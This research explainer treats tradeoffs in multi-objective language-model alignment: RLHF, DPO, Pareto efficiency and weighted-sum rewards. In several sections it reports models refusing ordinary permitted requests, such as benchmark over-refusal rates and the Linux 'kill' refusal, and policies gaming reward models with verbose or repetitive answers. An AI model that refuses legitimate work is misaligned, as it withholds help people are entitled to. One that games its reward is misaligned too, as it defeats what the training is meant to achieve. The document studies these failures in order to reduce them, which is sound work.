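# Avoiding extreme tradeoffs when aligning language models to several objectives

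## What is a tradeoff between alignment objectives, and when is it extreme?

Multi-objective alignment means fine-tuning a language model toward several qualities at once, usually helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Each quality is an *objective* that developers train the model for and score it on. These objectives partly conflict. A model that answers every question will sometimes help people do harm, while one that refuses everything remotely sensitive is safe but close to useless, so developers have to settle somewhere in between. They face a tradeoff whenever improving the model on one objective makes it worse on another.

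A tradeoff is *extreme* when a small sacrifice on one objective would bring a large gain on another. For example, training can produce a model with near-perfect harmlessness scores and hardly any helpfulness, even though a slightly less cautious model would be far more useful. Researchers in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with choosing among options, encountered the same problem in engineering and economics decades before language models existed. The field has definitions of "extreme" that are precise enough to compute, and several families of methods for picking a balanced option. To apply them to language models, it helps to know how a model acquires its objectives.

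### How developers fine-tune a model on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to answer, using examples of requests paired with good responses. Preference fine-tuning then trains it on which of two passable answers people would rather have, which it does not learn in the first two steps.

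The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits it into three steps. Developers first get a model that can follow requests. They then collect comparisons and train a *reward model* on them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

In the comparison step, people see a prompt x and two responses and pick the one they like better. (Another AI model now often does the picking.) The reward model gives each response y a number r(x, y). A standard assumption called the Bradley-Terry model links those numbers to the choices:

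P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. A gap of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The last step treats the language model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the high scorers. Without a brake this goes wrong. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under enough pressure will drift into responses that score well without being good. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more useful, and rare words that the policy repeats because they happen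 to raise the score. So developers subtract a penalty for straying, and maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model before this training step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the responses π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when π favors responses that were very improbable under π₀. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

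The policy that maximizes this quantity exactly gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β favors higher-scoring responses more strongly. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty in 2026. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL for much of training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

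Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to a similar place without a separate reward model. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards: if a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two responses answer the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training loss with no reward model in it:

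loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where y⁺ is the response people chose, y⁻ the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training widens the gap between the two, measured relative to the starting model. The appeal is largely practical. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, note that the usual form of RLHF has to hold four models in memory at once, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The KL penalty has not gone away, since β does the same job inside the loss.

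All of this assumes one reward. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Anyone who does this has to combine them, for example by mixing the data or by multiplying each reward by a weight and adding the results (a *weighted sum*). Any method of combining them helps set a balance between the objectives, even if nobody thought of it that way.

### The three objectives, and too much of each

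The criteria "helpful, honest and harmless" come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless model is not offensive or discriminatory, and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. An honest model gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Askell and colleagues wrote that the best behavior "will involve a compromise between" these criteria. They called all of the criteria at least somewhat subjective, and left responsibility for defining them with whoever deploys the model.

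Too much emphasis on helpfulness leads a model to comply with dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues trained some models only to be helpful, and testers could provoke them into harmful answers far more easily than models trained to be both helpful and harmless.

The same project had the opposite failure at an earlier stage, when many of its policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A model can score well on a harmful prompt by refusing, which is much easier than giving a good answer. Other chat models of that era refused harmless requests because of a single word. Lambert reproduces a reply in which an assistant declined to explain how to kill (stop) a Linux process because it is unethical to harm a living being. Lambert adds that such refusals have become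 less prominent, and that they were partly caused by deployment settings and the developers' guidelines for training data.

Excessive refusal is still common in some leading models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a panel of leading models on biology research prompts, and three of them refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of these and 95.3% of the prompts with a possible harmful use, so its refusals depended little on the risk. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. These rates are at the high end of the range, as the panel as a whole refused 20% of the legitimate prompts.

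*SSP-Bench* (2026) covers more everyday subjects and shows the same pattern in a milder form. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but complied with only 78% to 84% of benign prompts. Across all the models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836). *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites research that attributes needless refusals to models overgeneralizing from risky-sounding words, and it analyzes these refusals together with harmful compliance.

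Honesty taken too far is harder to document. The obvious symptom would be constant hedging. Lambert lists hedging among the signs of overdone training in early chat models, but does not tie it to honesty training in particular. It is also odd to call such hedging an excess of honesty, because by the calibration standard of Askell and colleagues, a model that sounds unsure about things it nearly always gets right is misreporting its own knowledge. A reward model that favors cautious phrasing would still give those answers a high honesty score, even though they are less honest.

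None of these figures shows whether the sacrifice was necessary. A model that refuses a fifth of harmless prompts may be impossible to make equally safe with fewer refusals, or it may just be badly trained. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms from operations research.

### Five candidate policies

Suppose a developer has produced five versions of a model and scored each from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. The numbers are invented, and honesty stays out so that the example fits on a flat graph:

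- A (1.00, 0.00)
- B (0.90, 0.50)
- C (0.68, 0.65)
- D (0.50, 0.85)
- E (0.00, 1.00)

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, C would dominate a sixth policy at (0.60, 0.60) because C is better on both objectives. Choosing the sixth policy would be a mistake however one weighs the two objectives. None of the original five policies dominates another, because helpfulness falls and harmlessness rises at each step from A to E.

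The *Pareto front* is the set of scores of all policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Here it has five points. Developers cannot list every policy that training a real model might have produced, so they work with a handful of samples and hope that these lie close to the true front.

Two other points serve as references for measurement. The *ideal point* combines the best value of each objective on the front, here (1.00, 1.00), and the *nadir point* combines the worst value of each, here (0.00, 0.00). The objectives conflict, meaning that no candidate reaches the ideal point.

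Dominance rules out only outright mistakes. It does not exclude A, which does anything anyone asks, or E, which is perfectly safe but never useful.

### Putting a limit on the exchange rate

A seems to give up too much harmlessness for the helpfulness it gains. Moving from A to B loses 0.10 of helpfulness and gains 0.50 of harmlessness, or five units gained for each unit lost. This ratio is the *exchange rate*. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution when the steps are very small.

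Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, used this ratio of gain to loss to exclude some points on the Pareto front. In one example, the objectives are to maximize f₁ = x² and f₂ = −x³, where x is zero or larger. The point x = 0 is on the Pareto front because any increase in x makes f₂ worse. But moving from there to x = 0.1 gains 0.01 in f₁ and loses only 0.001 in f₂, a ratio of 10. Moving to x = 0.01 instead gives a ratio of 100. In general the ratio is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so anyone who wants even slightly more of f₁ has a reason to leave x = 0.

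Geoffrion's remedy was to demand a ceiling. A point x⁰ on the front is *properly efficient* if there is some finite number M > 0 that works for every objective i and every alternative x with fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(x⁰). To work, M needs at least one other objective j that gets worse, with

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x⁰)] / [fⱼ(x⁰) − fⱼ(x)] ≤ M

With two objectives, j can only be the other one, but with three, a large loss in either of the others is enough. For example, a move away from the point might greatly improve harmlessness while reducing helpfulness only slightly, and the point would still pass if the same move greatly reduced honesty.

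The definition only requires M to be finite, so even a million is allowed. In a finite list of candidates every ratio is finite, so A and E are both properly efficient and the definition excludes none of them. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) therefore adds a second condition, that M must not exceed a limit L, which someone picks in advance. It calls a point that meets both conditions *L-practically properly efficient*.

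The idea is older than that name. In *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions*, Kesarwani, Shukla and colleagues (2019) had already worked with a bound that the *decision maker*, the person whose preferences settle the choice, sets beforehand. They pointed out that Geoffrion's bound is not known in advance and changes from point to point. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp mainly contribute a way to find, with little computation, where the acceptable stretch of a front begins and ends.

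For the five candidates, the smallest M that works for each policy is the exchange rate of the best bargain on offer to someone leaving it:

| Policy | Best bargain on leaving | Smallest M |
|---|---|---|
| A | to B: gain 0.50 harmlessness, lose 0.10 helpfulness | 5.0 |
| B | to D: gain 0.35 harmlessness, lose 0.40 helpfulness | 0.88 |
| C | to B: gain 0.22 helpfulness, lose 0.15 harmlessness | 1.5 |
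| D | to B: gain 0.40 helpfulness, lose 0.35 harmlessness | 1.1 |
| E | to D: gain 0.50 helpfulness, lose 0.15 harmlessness | 3.3 |

With L = 3, A and E are excluded, and B, C and D remain. Both excluded policies are the best available on a single objective. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp observe that very lopsided exchange rates often occur near the points that optimize one objective and ignore the rest.

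These regions can take up a surprisingly large part of a front. In their test case, a control problem for heating and ventilation, only 186 of 1,520 sampled points remained after filtering. More than 87% of the computation had gone into options they regard as irrelevant in practice. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for language models, whose fronts may have quite different shapes.

### Who picks L, and on what scale

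L = 3 gives a sensible-looking answer for the five policies, but there is no mathematical reason to choose it. A limit just under 20, as in the ventilation example, would keep both A and E. L = 1 leaves only B, and L = 0.8 rules out all five.

L reflects a judgement about how much one objective is worth relative to the other. A developer who stays at A when B is available values one point of helpfulness more than five points of harmlessness, and one who stays at E when D is available values one point of harmlessness more than 3.3 points of helpfulness. Someone who sets L = 3 judges both positions unreasonable. But a developer whose model could assist with biological weapons might well value a point of harmlessness as much as ten points of helpfulness, and so would not consider E extreme. That developer would be unlikely to accept A as well, yet the definition uses the same L for trades in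 both directions.

The limit also depends on the scale used to score each objective. Suppose harmlessness were scored from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, with the policies unchanged. Every gain or loss in harmlessness would be five times as large. The smallest M would rise to 25 for A, 4.4 for B and 5.6 for C, while it would be 1.5 for D and 0.67 for E. L = 3 would then keep D and E and reject A, B and C, so the policy that is never useful would pass while B and C would not. This problem arises with reward models because their scores come from fitting people's choices on one objective at a time, and nothing makes a point of helpfulness the same size as a point of harmlessness.

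Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp had the same problem. Their method worked as intended on a test problem with three objectives of equal range. When they stretched the ranges to the proportions 1, 3 and 9, it no longer cut only the irrelevant regions. They fix this by normalizing each objective by the distance between its ideal and nadir values before applying the limit, so that every objective has the same unit range. The five policies' scores are already normalized this way.

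Normalizing makes the difficulty harder to see, because the ideal and nadir points depend on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose the developer had never trained E. Helpfulness would then run only from 0.50 to 1.00 and harmlessness from 0.00 to 0.85. After rescaling, the move from A to B gains 0.59 in harmlessness and loses 0.20 in helpfulness, an exchange rate of 2.9. A would then fall under the limit L = 3 and count as acceptable, even though the policy itself is unchanged. Adding candidates can matter just as much. On the original scale, one more policy at (0.99, 0.20) would raise the smallest M for A from 5 to 20. A developer using such a limit should fix the scale and the pool of candidates before looking at which policies survive.

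## How much do helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty really conflict?

Some conflict between objectives is unavoidable. For example, no answer to a request for bomb-building instructions is both complete and harmless. Most requests don't force this choice, but training on one objective often makes a model worse on another even where a response could satisfy both. The conflict can look larger than it is because the preference data contain contradictory labels, the scoring is flawed, or the model has not yet learned responses that do well on every objective.

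### Training on one objective at a time

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, started from a version of Llama 3 that could follow instructions but had no preference training. They used DPO to train one copy on safety comparisons from the SafeRLHF dataset and another on helpfulness comparisons from HelpSteer2. They measured harmlessness as the share of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B judged safe. They measured helpfulness as the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where a judge model compares two responses and is prompted to ignore any harm.

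| DPO training | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |

None of these three models beats another on both scores. The scores come from different prompts, so refusing a request from AdvBench can't lower the win rate on AlpacaEval. The safety-trained model's lower win rate must come from refusing some ordinary tasks or answering them less well.

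The conflict also shows up in individual responses. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) scored responses from the small model Phi-2 with one reward model per objective. The rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was −0.51 on one dataset and −0.61 on another. Both datasets contain many harmful requests, for which a fuller answer is usually more harmful, so the choice of datasets partly explains the negative correlation.

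Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied agents, which act through tools instead of only answering, on the ToolEmu benchmark. It has 144 tasks with simulated tools, and an evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and again on helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate, but an agent could do damage while carrying them out. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much larger. An agent that guessed the dose scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Agents that look up what they need before acting typically get full marks on both.

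Plaut collected attempts by 27 models and used them to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. Some runs trained for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one after the other, and some for the average of both. The results were scored by a different evaluator from the one used for the training data, so a model could not gain by learning one evaluator's quirks. Across all runs, larger gains in safety tended to come with smaller gains or larger losses in helpfulness, and the results lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once gave results on the same line.

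Yet the two scores were almost unrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), which included attempts that did well on both. The steady tradeoff therefore emerged during training, and Plaut does not know why. DPO may be unable to find strategies that do well on both scores, or there may have been too few examples, since far fewer pairs were suitable for joint training than for training on one score. The order of training also mattered. About 84% of the safety gain survived later training on helpfulness, while later safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. These results come from one benchmark and one training method, but they suggest that a tradeoff between trained models may not reflect a conflict between the objectives themselves.

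### Predicting which objectives conflict

If conflict varies from one pair of objectives to another, a developer would like to know in advance which pairs need a compromise. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two cheap measurements for this on seven pairs, each combining helpfulness with a second objective. They trained with multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which changes the DPO loss to

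loss = −log σ( [β·d − (1 − w)·m] / w )

Here d is the gap between the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ in the ordinary DPO loss, before multiplying by β, for a pair labelled for helpfulness. The margin m is how much higher a reward model for the second objective scores y⁺ than y⁻, and w is the weight on helpfulness. Training pulls β·d toward w times the difference in helpfulness reward plus (1 − w) times m, so the policy ends up optimizing a weighted sum of the two rewards.

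Tsoi and Dönmez's first measurement is the *conflict rate*, the share of response pairs in the training data where the better response depends on which of the two objectives is used. For the second, they have the starting model answer 400 prompts, score each answer on both objectives with the reward model ArmoRM, and compute the correlation between the scores. A low conflict rate and a high correlation suggest that one model can improve on both objectives.

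Four of the second objectives come from HelpSteer, a dataset rated by humans, and three come from UltraFeedback, which was rated by GPT-4. LLaMA-2-7B was trained on HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B on UltraFeedback. Verbosity appears twice, once with training toward longer answers and once with training toward shorter ones.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both objectives improved |
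|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.03 | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.07 | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | 0.23 | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Less verbosity (HelpSteer) | 0.77 | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.16 | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.18 | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.19 | 0.81 | None |

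The measurements worked on HelpSteer. With w = 0.1, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702, so neither had to be traded for the other. Helpfulness and brevity had the highest conflict rate and showed a clear tradeoff, shifting from short answers to helpful ones as the weight increased.

The predictions failed on UltraFeedback. All three objectives looked compatible with helpfulness, but every trained model scored lower than the starting model on the second objective.

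### Flawed scoring

The UltraFeedback models began to ramble after training. Their answers averaged between about 600 and 970 words, up from 234 for the starting model, and in most settings more than 90% of the answers repeated some four-word sequence. In the honesty runs, helpfulness also fell at every weight. Because these models got worse at both objectives, their results don't show a tradeoff, in which one score would rise as the other fell.

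Tsoi and Dönmez then had the same models write their answers again with a repetition penalty, which cut their length by more than half. Scores hardly changed on HelpSteer but rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on UltraFeedback. Honesty was now 0.548 to 0.553, slightly above the starting model's 0.535, and helpfulness improved as well. Truthfulness recovered only partly, to 0.543 to 0.574, compared with 0.595 for the starting model, and was lowest where helpfulness had the most weight. So the conflict with honesty disappeared, but a smaller conflict with truthfulness may be real.

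Even this result depends on the scorer. ArmoRM may penalize repetition itself, or the new answers may really be better, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. ArmoRM was also trained partly on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Each setting had only one training run.

A reward model can also build a conflict into its scores. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. One of their tests, XSTest, includes harmless questions that look dangerous. The harmlessness-only reward models ranked the right response first for 98.7% of the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, but for only 5.8% of those it should answer. A policy trained on such scores would learn to refuse nearly everything that looks risky, and the loss of helpfulness would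 come from the reward model.

Combining the objectives in one reward model did not solve this. Of the comparisons that at least one specialized reward model got right, the combined model also got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. Nearly half of the neurons most associated with one objective were also associated with the other. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from the specialized models into the combined one, activity from the helpfulness model and activity from the harmlessness model moved its scores in opposite directions. Larger reward models may have enough capacity to keep the objectives separate, but these experiments could not test that.

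One of Tanwar and Atanasova's results seems to show the objectives helping each other. On tests built around answers that look good but miss the point, the harmlessness-only reward models beat the helpfulness-only ones, by 74% to 23% in one case. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. But the same harmlessness-only models were right on just 18% of the easy AlpacaEval comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. They may just prefer whichever answer looks less helpful, which is the correct choice when the wrong answer is designed to look better.

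### Contradictory preference pairs

Training data can favor different responses for different objectives, even with perfect scoring. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favored different responses in 53.8% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected if the labels were random. In HelpSteer, 11.9% of pairs had some disagreement among three objectives, and 17.9% had some among five.

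A weighted DPO loss shows what such a pair does to training. Suppose the first objective prefers y₁ and has weight w, while the second prefers y₂ and has weight 1 − w. Let z be β times the DPO gap between y₁ and y₂. The combined loss is

loss = −w · log σ(z) − (1 − w) · log σ(−z)

When the two objectives disagree about a pair, their combined loss is smallest at σ(z) = w, where w is the weight on the objective that prefers y₁. With equal weights, z = 0, so the policy keeps the two responses in the same proportion as the starting model and learns nothing from the pair. With w = 0.7, training stops at z = 0.85. If both objectives had preferred y₁, training would have kept pushing z upward. Li and colleagues describe the two losses as exact opposites, which is a little too strong, since they balance at a point that depends on the weights.

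To measure how much conflicting preferences hurt training, Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They trained Alpaca-7B with MODPO and with a method that merges separately trained models, and repeated part of the test on LLaMA-2-7B. More conflicts lowered the whole Pareto front. At 90%, the merged models were hardly better than the model before training.

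However, throwing out the conflicting pairs also narrowed the range of tradeoffs to choose from. The formula suggests why. When the objectives agree on every pair, their labels are identical, so changing the weights has no effect. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, likewise argue for keeping the conflicts that carry information. Their method picks which pair to label next and on which objective, favoring labels expected to correct the policy's current preference. With 1,800 labels chosen this way on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, Llama-3.2-3B scored 7.66 on its weaker objective, compared with 3.79 when the labels were chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on datasets with four or five objectives. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the conflicting pairs, but in separate tests, Vu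 and colleagues found that excluding them indiscriminately made the models worse.

Li and colleagues instead looked for a third response that beats both originals on both objectives. The model drafts responses under several weightings, criticizes and revises them, and keeps only those that score higher than both originals on its own reward estimates. Training on these responses raised the average reward on BeaverTails by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. The model could produce better responses than the original data contained.

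### Raising the ceiling

Huang and colleagues trace the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to the prompts. When they sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each safety prompt, more than 30% got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more did not help. If a prompt asks only for something dangerous, the safe responses are refusals, and a model trained on them mostly learns to refuse.

The MORA method rewrites prompts so that each contains both a harmless request and a dangerous one. For example, a user might ask for help with a spreadsheet and also ask how to break into a colleague's email. The right response is a partial refusal, which helps with the spreadsheet and declines to help with the email.

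MORA starts from safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5 out of 5. Another language model blends each prompt with an ordinary request in four ways, and the model in training answers each version eight times. Llama-Guard-3-8B sorts the answers into safe and unsafe, while a reward model scores their quality. MORA drops any version whose eight answers are all safe or all unsafe. It then picks the remaining version with the widest quality gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as a DPO pair. This produced 5,856 examples, which replaced the pure safety data.

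With MORA, Llama 3 trained on safety and helpfulness together reached 96.5% on harmlessness and 79.1% on helpfulness. Plain DPO on a mixture of the original data reached 56.2% and 71.1%. The strongest competing methods reached about 94% or 95% on harmlessness and around 70% on helpfulness. MORA's model also dominates both single-objective models in the first table. That comparison is not exact, because MORA's helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback instead of HelpSteer2, but those two models were evidently far from the true Pareto front.

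"Breaking" the ceiling still overstates the result. Llama-Guard-3-8B was used both to select training examples and to score the final model's harmlessness, so some of the gain may come from learning what that classifier scores highly. AdvBench's requests are also openly harmful, so success there gives little information about borderline requests, such as the biology questions that several leading models refuse too often. A tradeoff may also remain at the higher level. In a different setup that added truthfulness and trained on the objectives one after another, MORA scored 99.7% on harmlessness and 76.6% on helpfulness, so neither of the two MORA models is better than the other on both.

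How much these goals conflict also depends on the model's capability. In Plaut's data, GPT-5.1 averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.25 and 1.39 before Plaut trained it. A stronger model can notice that a dose is missing and work out how to find it, while a weaker one has to guess or stop.

### Where honesty fits in

Most of this research concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, and it often leaves out honesty. Askell and colleagues pointed out that honesty can be derived from the other two criteria, because an assistant that serves people well will be honest if people value honesty. An honest answer can still be useless or dangerous, so honesty does not guarantee the other two. They kept honesty as a separate criterion. Measurements of honesty cover several different things.

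Honesty appears to conflict with helpfulness less than harmlessness does. In the UltraFeedback data, helpfulness disagreed with honesty on 18% of pairs and with truthfulness on 19%, about a third of the rate for helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. Plain DPO on data for all three objectives raised Llama 3's score from 53.4 to 67.0, and MORA raised it to 72.5. Both methods also improved helpfulness and harmlessness. These results fit poorly with the truthfulness losses that Tsoi and Dönmez reported, though TruthfulQA tests something narrower than the truthfulness of whole answers.

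*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares pairs of reward models on dialogue and summarization. In dialogue, the two reward models systematically ranked responses in opposite orders. In summarization, their agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance, so the objectives were nearly independent. When one reward model scored summary quality and the other scored faithfulness to the source text, policies trained for different weightings of the two gave almost identical responses, so one policy could serve both objectives.

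Training a model to admit ignorance also seems to reduce its helpfulness very little, but the evidence is weaker. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes training a model to decline questions it can't answer. GPT-4 rated the model's helpfulness at 8.62 out of 10 before this training and 8.61 after. However, the test prompts covered tasks such as summarization and creative writing, where the model had little reason to decline, so the ratings don't measure how many useful answers to factual questions users lost.

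Honesty suffers most in calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have been through the developer's full fine-tuning. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the error rose from 0.02–0.07 in the base Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to 0.33–0.66 after tuning. The tuned models were far more confident but about as accurate.

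Hu and colleagues then merged each base model with its tuned version by interpolating between their weights. Some merged models were more accurate than both the base and tuned models. The merged models were usually better calibrated than the tuned model but worse calibrated than the base model. The table below shows the results for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and its last column measures how well the model avoids toxic content.

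| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Instruction following (%) | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| Merge, 40% tuned | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| Merge, 90% tuned | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| Tuned | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The 40% merge beats the tuned model on both accuracy and calibration, but it follows instructions only about half as reliably, and its safety score falls back to the base model's level. The 90% merge keeps nearly all of the tuned model's instruction following, but its safety score is still 28 points lower and its calibration is only modestly better.

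## Why can a weighted sum of rewards land on an extreme policy?

The simplest way to train for two objectives at once is to turn them into one. The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1, and training maximizes

w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness

Most systems that extend RLHF to several reward models combine the rewards in a weighted sum, with a separate weight for each objective, according to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). With two objectives, even equal weights can produce a policy at one end of the Pareto front, depending on the shape of the front, the scale of the rewards and how strongly training optimizes the sum.

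### A line pushed outward

If we plot helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical one, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). Higher sums lie on parallel lines further out. The attainable set contains all the scores that some policy can achieve, and the best policy is at the last point the line touches as it moves outward through this set. Changing w only changes the angle of the line.

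For the five candidate policies, the result is:

| Weight on helpfulness | Best policy | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.231 | E | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 0.231 to 0.467 | D | 0.50, 0.85 |
| 0.467 to 0.833 | B | 0.90, 0.50 |
| Above 0.833 | A | 1.00, 0.00 |

C never has the highest score, because it scores higher than D only when w is above 0.526 and higher than B only when w is below 0.405. A point on the front that is best under some choice of weights is a *supported point*. C is unsupported because it lies slightly inside the straight line from D to B.

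The table also shows that a small change in weight can change the outcome abruptly. At w = 0.46 the best policy is D, and at w = 0.47 it is B, which is 0.40 more helpful and 0.35 less harmless. No weight gives a result in between. B and D tie exactly at the boundary. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) proved in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* that for almost every set of positive weights, all the best solutions have the same score on each objective. With two objectives, the exceptions can be listed one by one, and this example has three.

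### What moderate weights guarantee

The boundaries in the table correspond to exchange rates. A weight of 0.833 on helpfulness makes one point of helpfulness worth 0.833/0.167 = 5 points of harmlessness, which is the exchange rate for moving from A to B.

In general, the weights limit the exchange rate. Suppose a policy maximizes the weighted sum, and an alternative would gain Δs in harmlessness and lose Δh in helpfulness. The alternative can't have a higher sum, so (1 − w) · Δs ≤ w · Δh, and the exchange rate Δs/Δh is at most w/(1 − w). For trades in the other direction, the limit is (1 − w)/w. With the limit L = 3 from the earlier example, any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 rules out an extreme tradeoff.

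The guarantee holds only if training reaches the maximum and the rewards use the same scale as the scores to which L applies. The second condition easily fails with separately trained reward models. If the harmlessness reward ran from 0 to 5, as in the earlier example, equal weights would give E a sum of 2.50, D 2.38 and B 1.70. The developer would get E, the policy that is never useful, even though the weights look balanced, because the effective weight on helpfulness would be one sixth.

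Even when the rewards are on the same scale, a weighted sum lets a gain on one objective make up for any loss on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this when the loss breaches a requirement that should be non-negotiable, such as safety or privacy.

### Straight and nearly straight fronts

A policy can also be at the end of the front without making an extreme tradeoff. Suppose the front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so that gaining a point of helpfulness always means losing a point of harmlessness. At w = 0.51 the maximum is (1, 0), at w = 0.49 it is (0, 1), and at w = 0.50 every point on the line ties. The exchange rate is 1 everywhere, so no policy on the line makes an extreme tradeoff by the definition, but a developer who wanted balance would be unhappy with either end.

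Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example with two possible responses that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). A policy can choose between them at random, and its average scores then lie on the line between the two points. Every Pareto optimal policy is best at equal weights, so the developer can't use the weights to pick one. (Tchebycheff scoring, which measures the distance from a target, can.)

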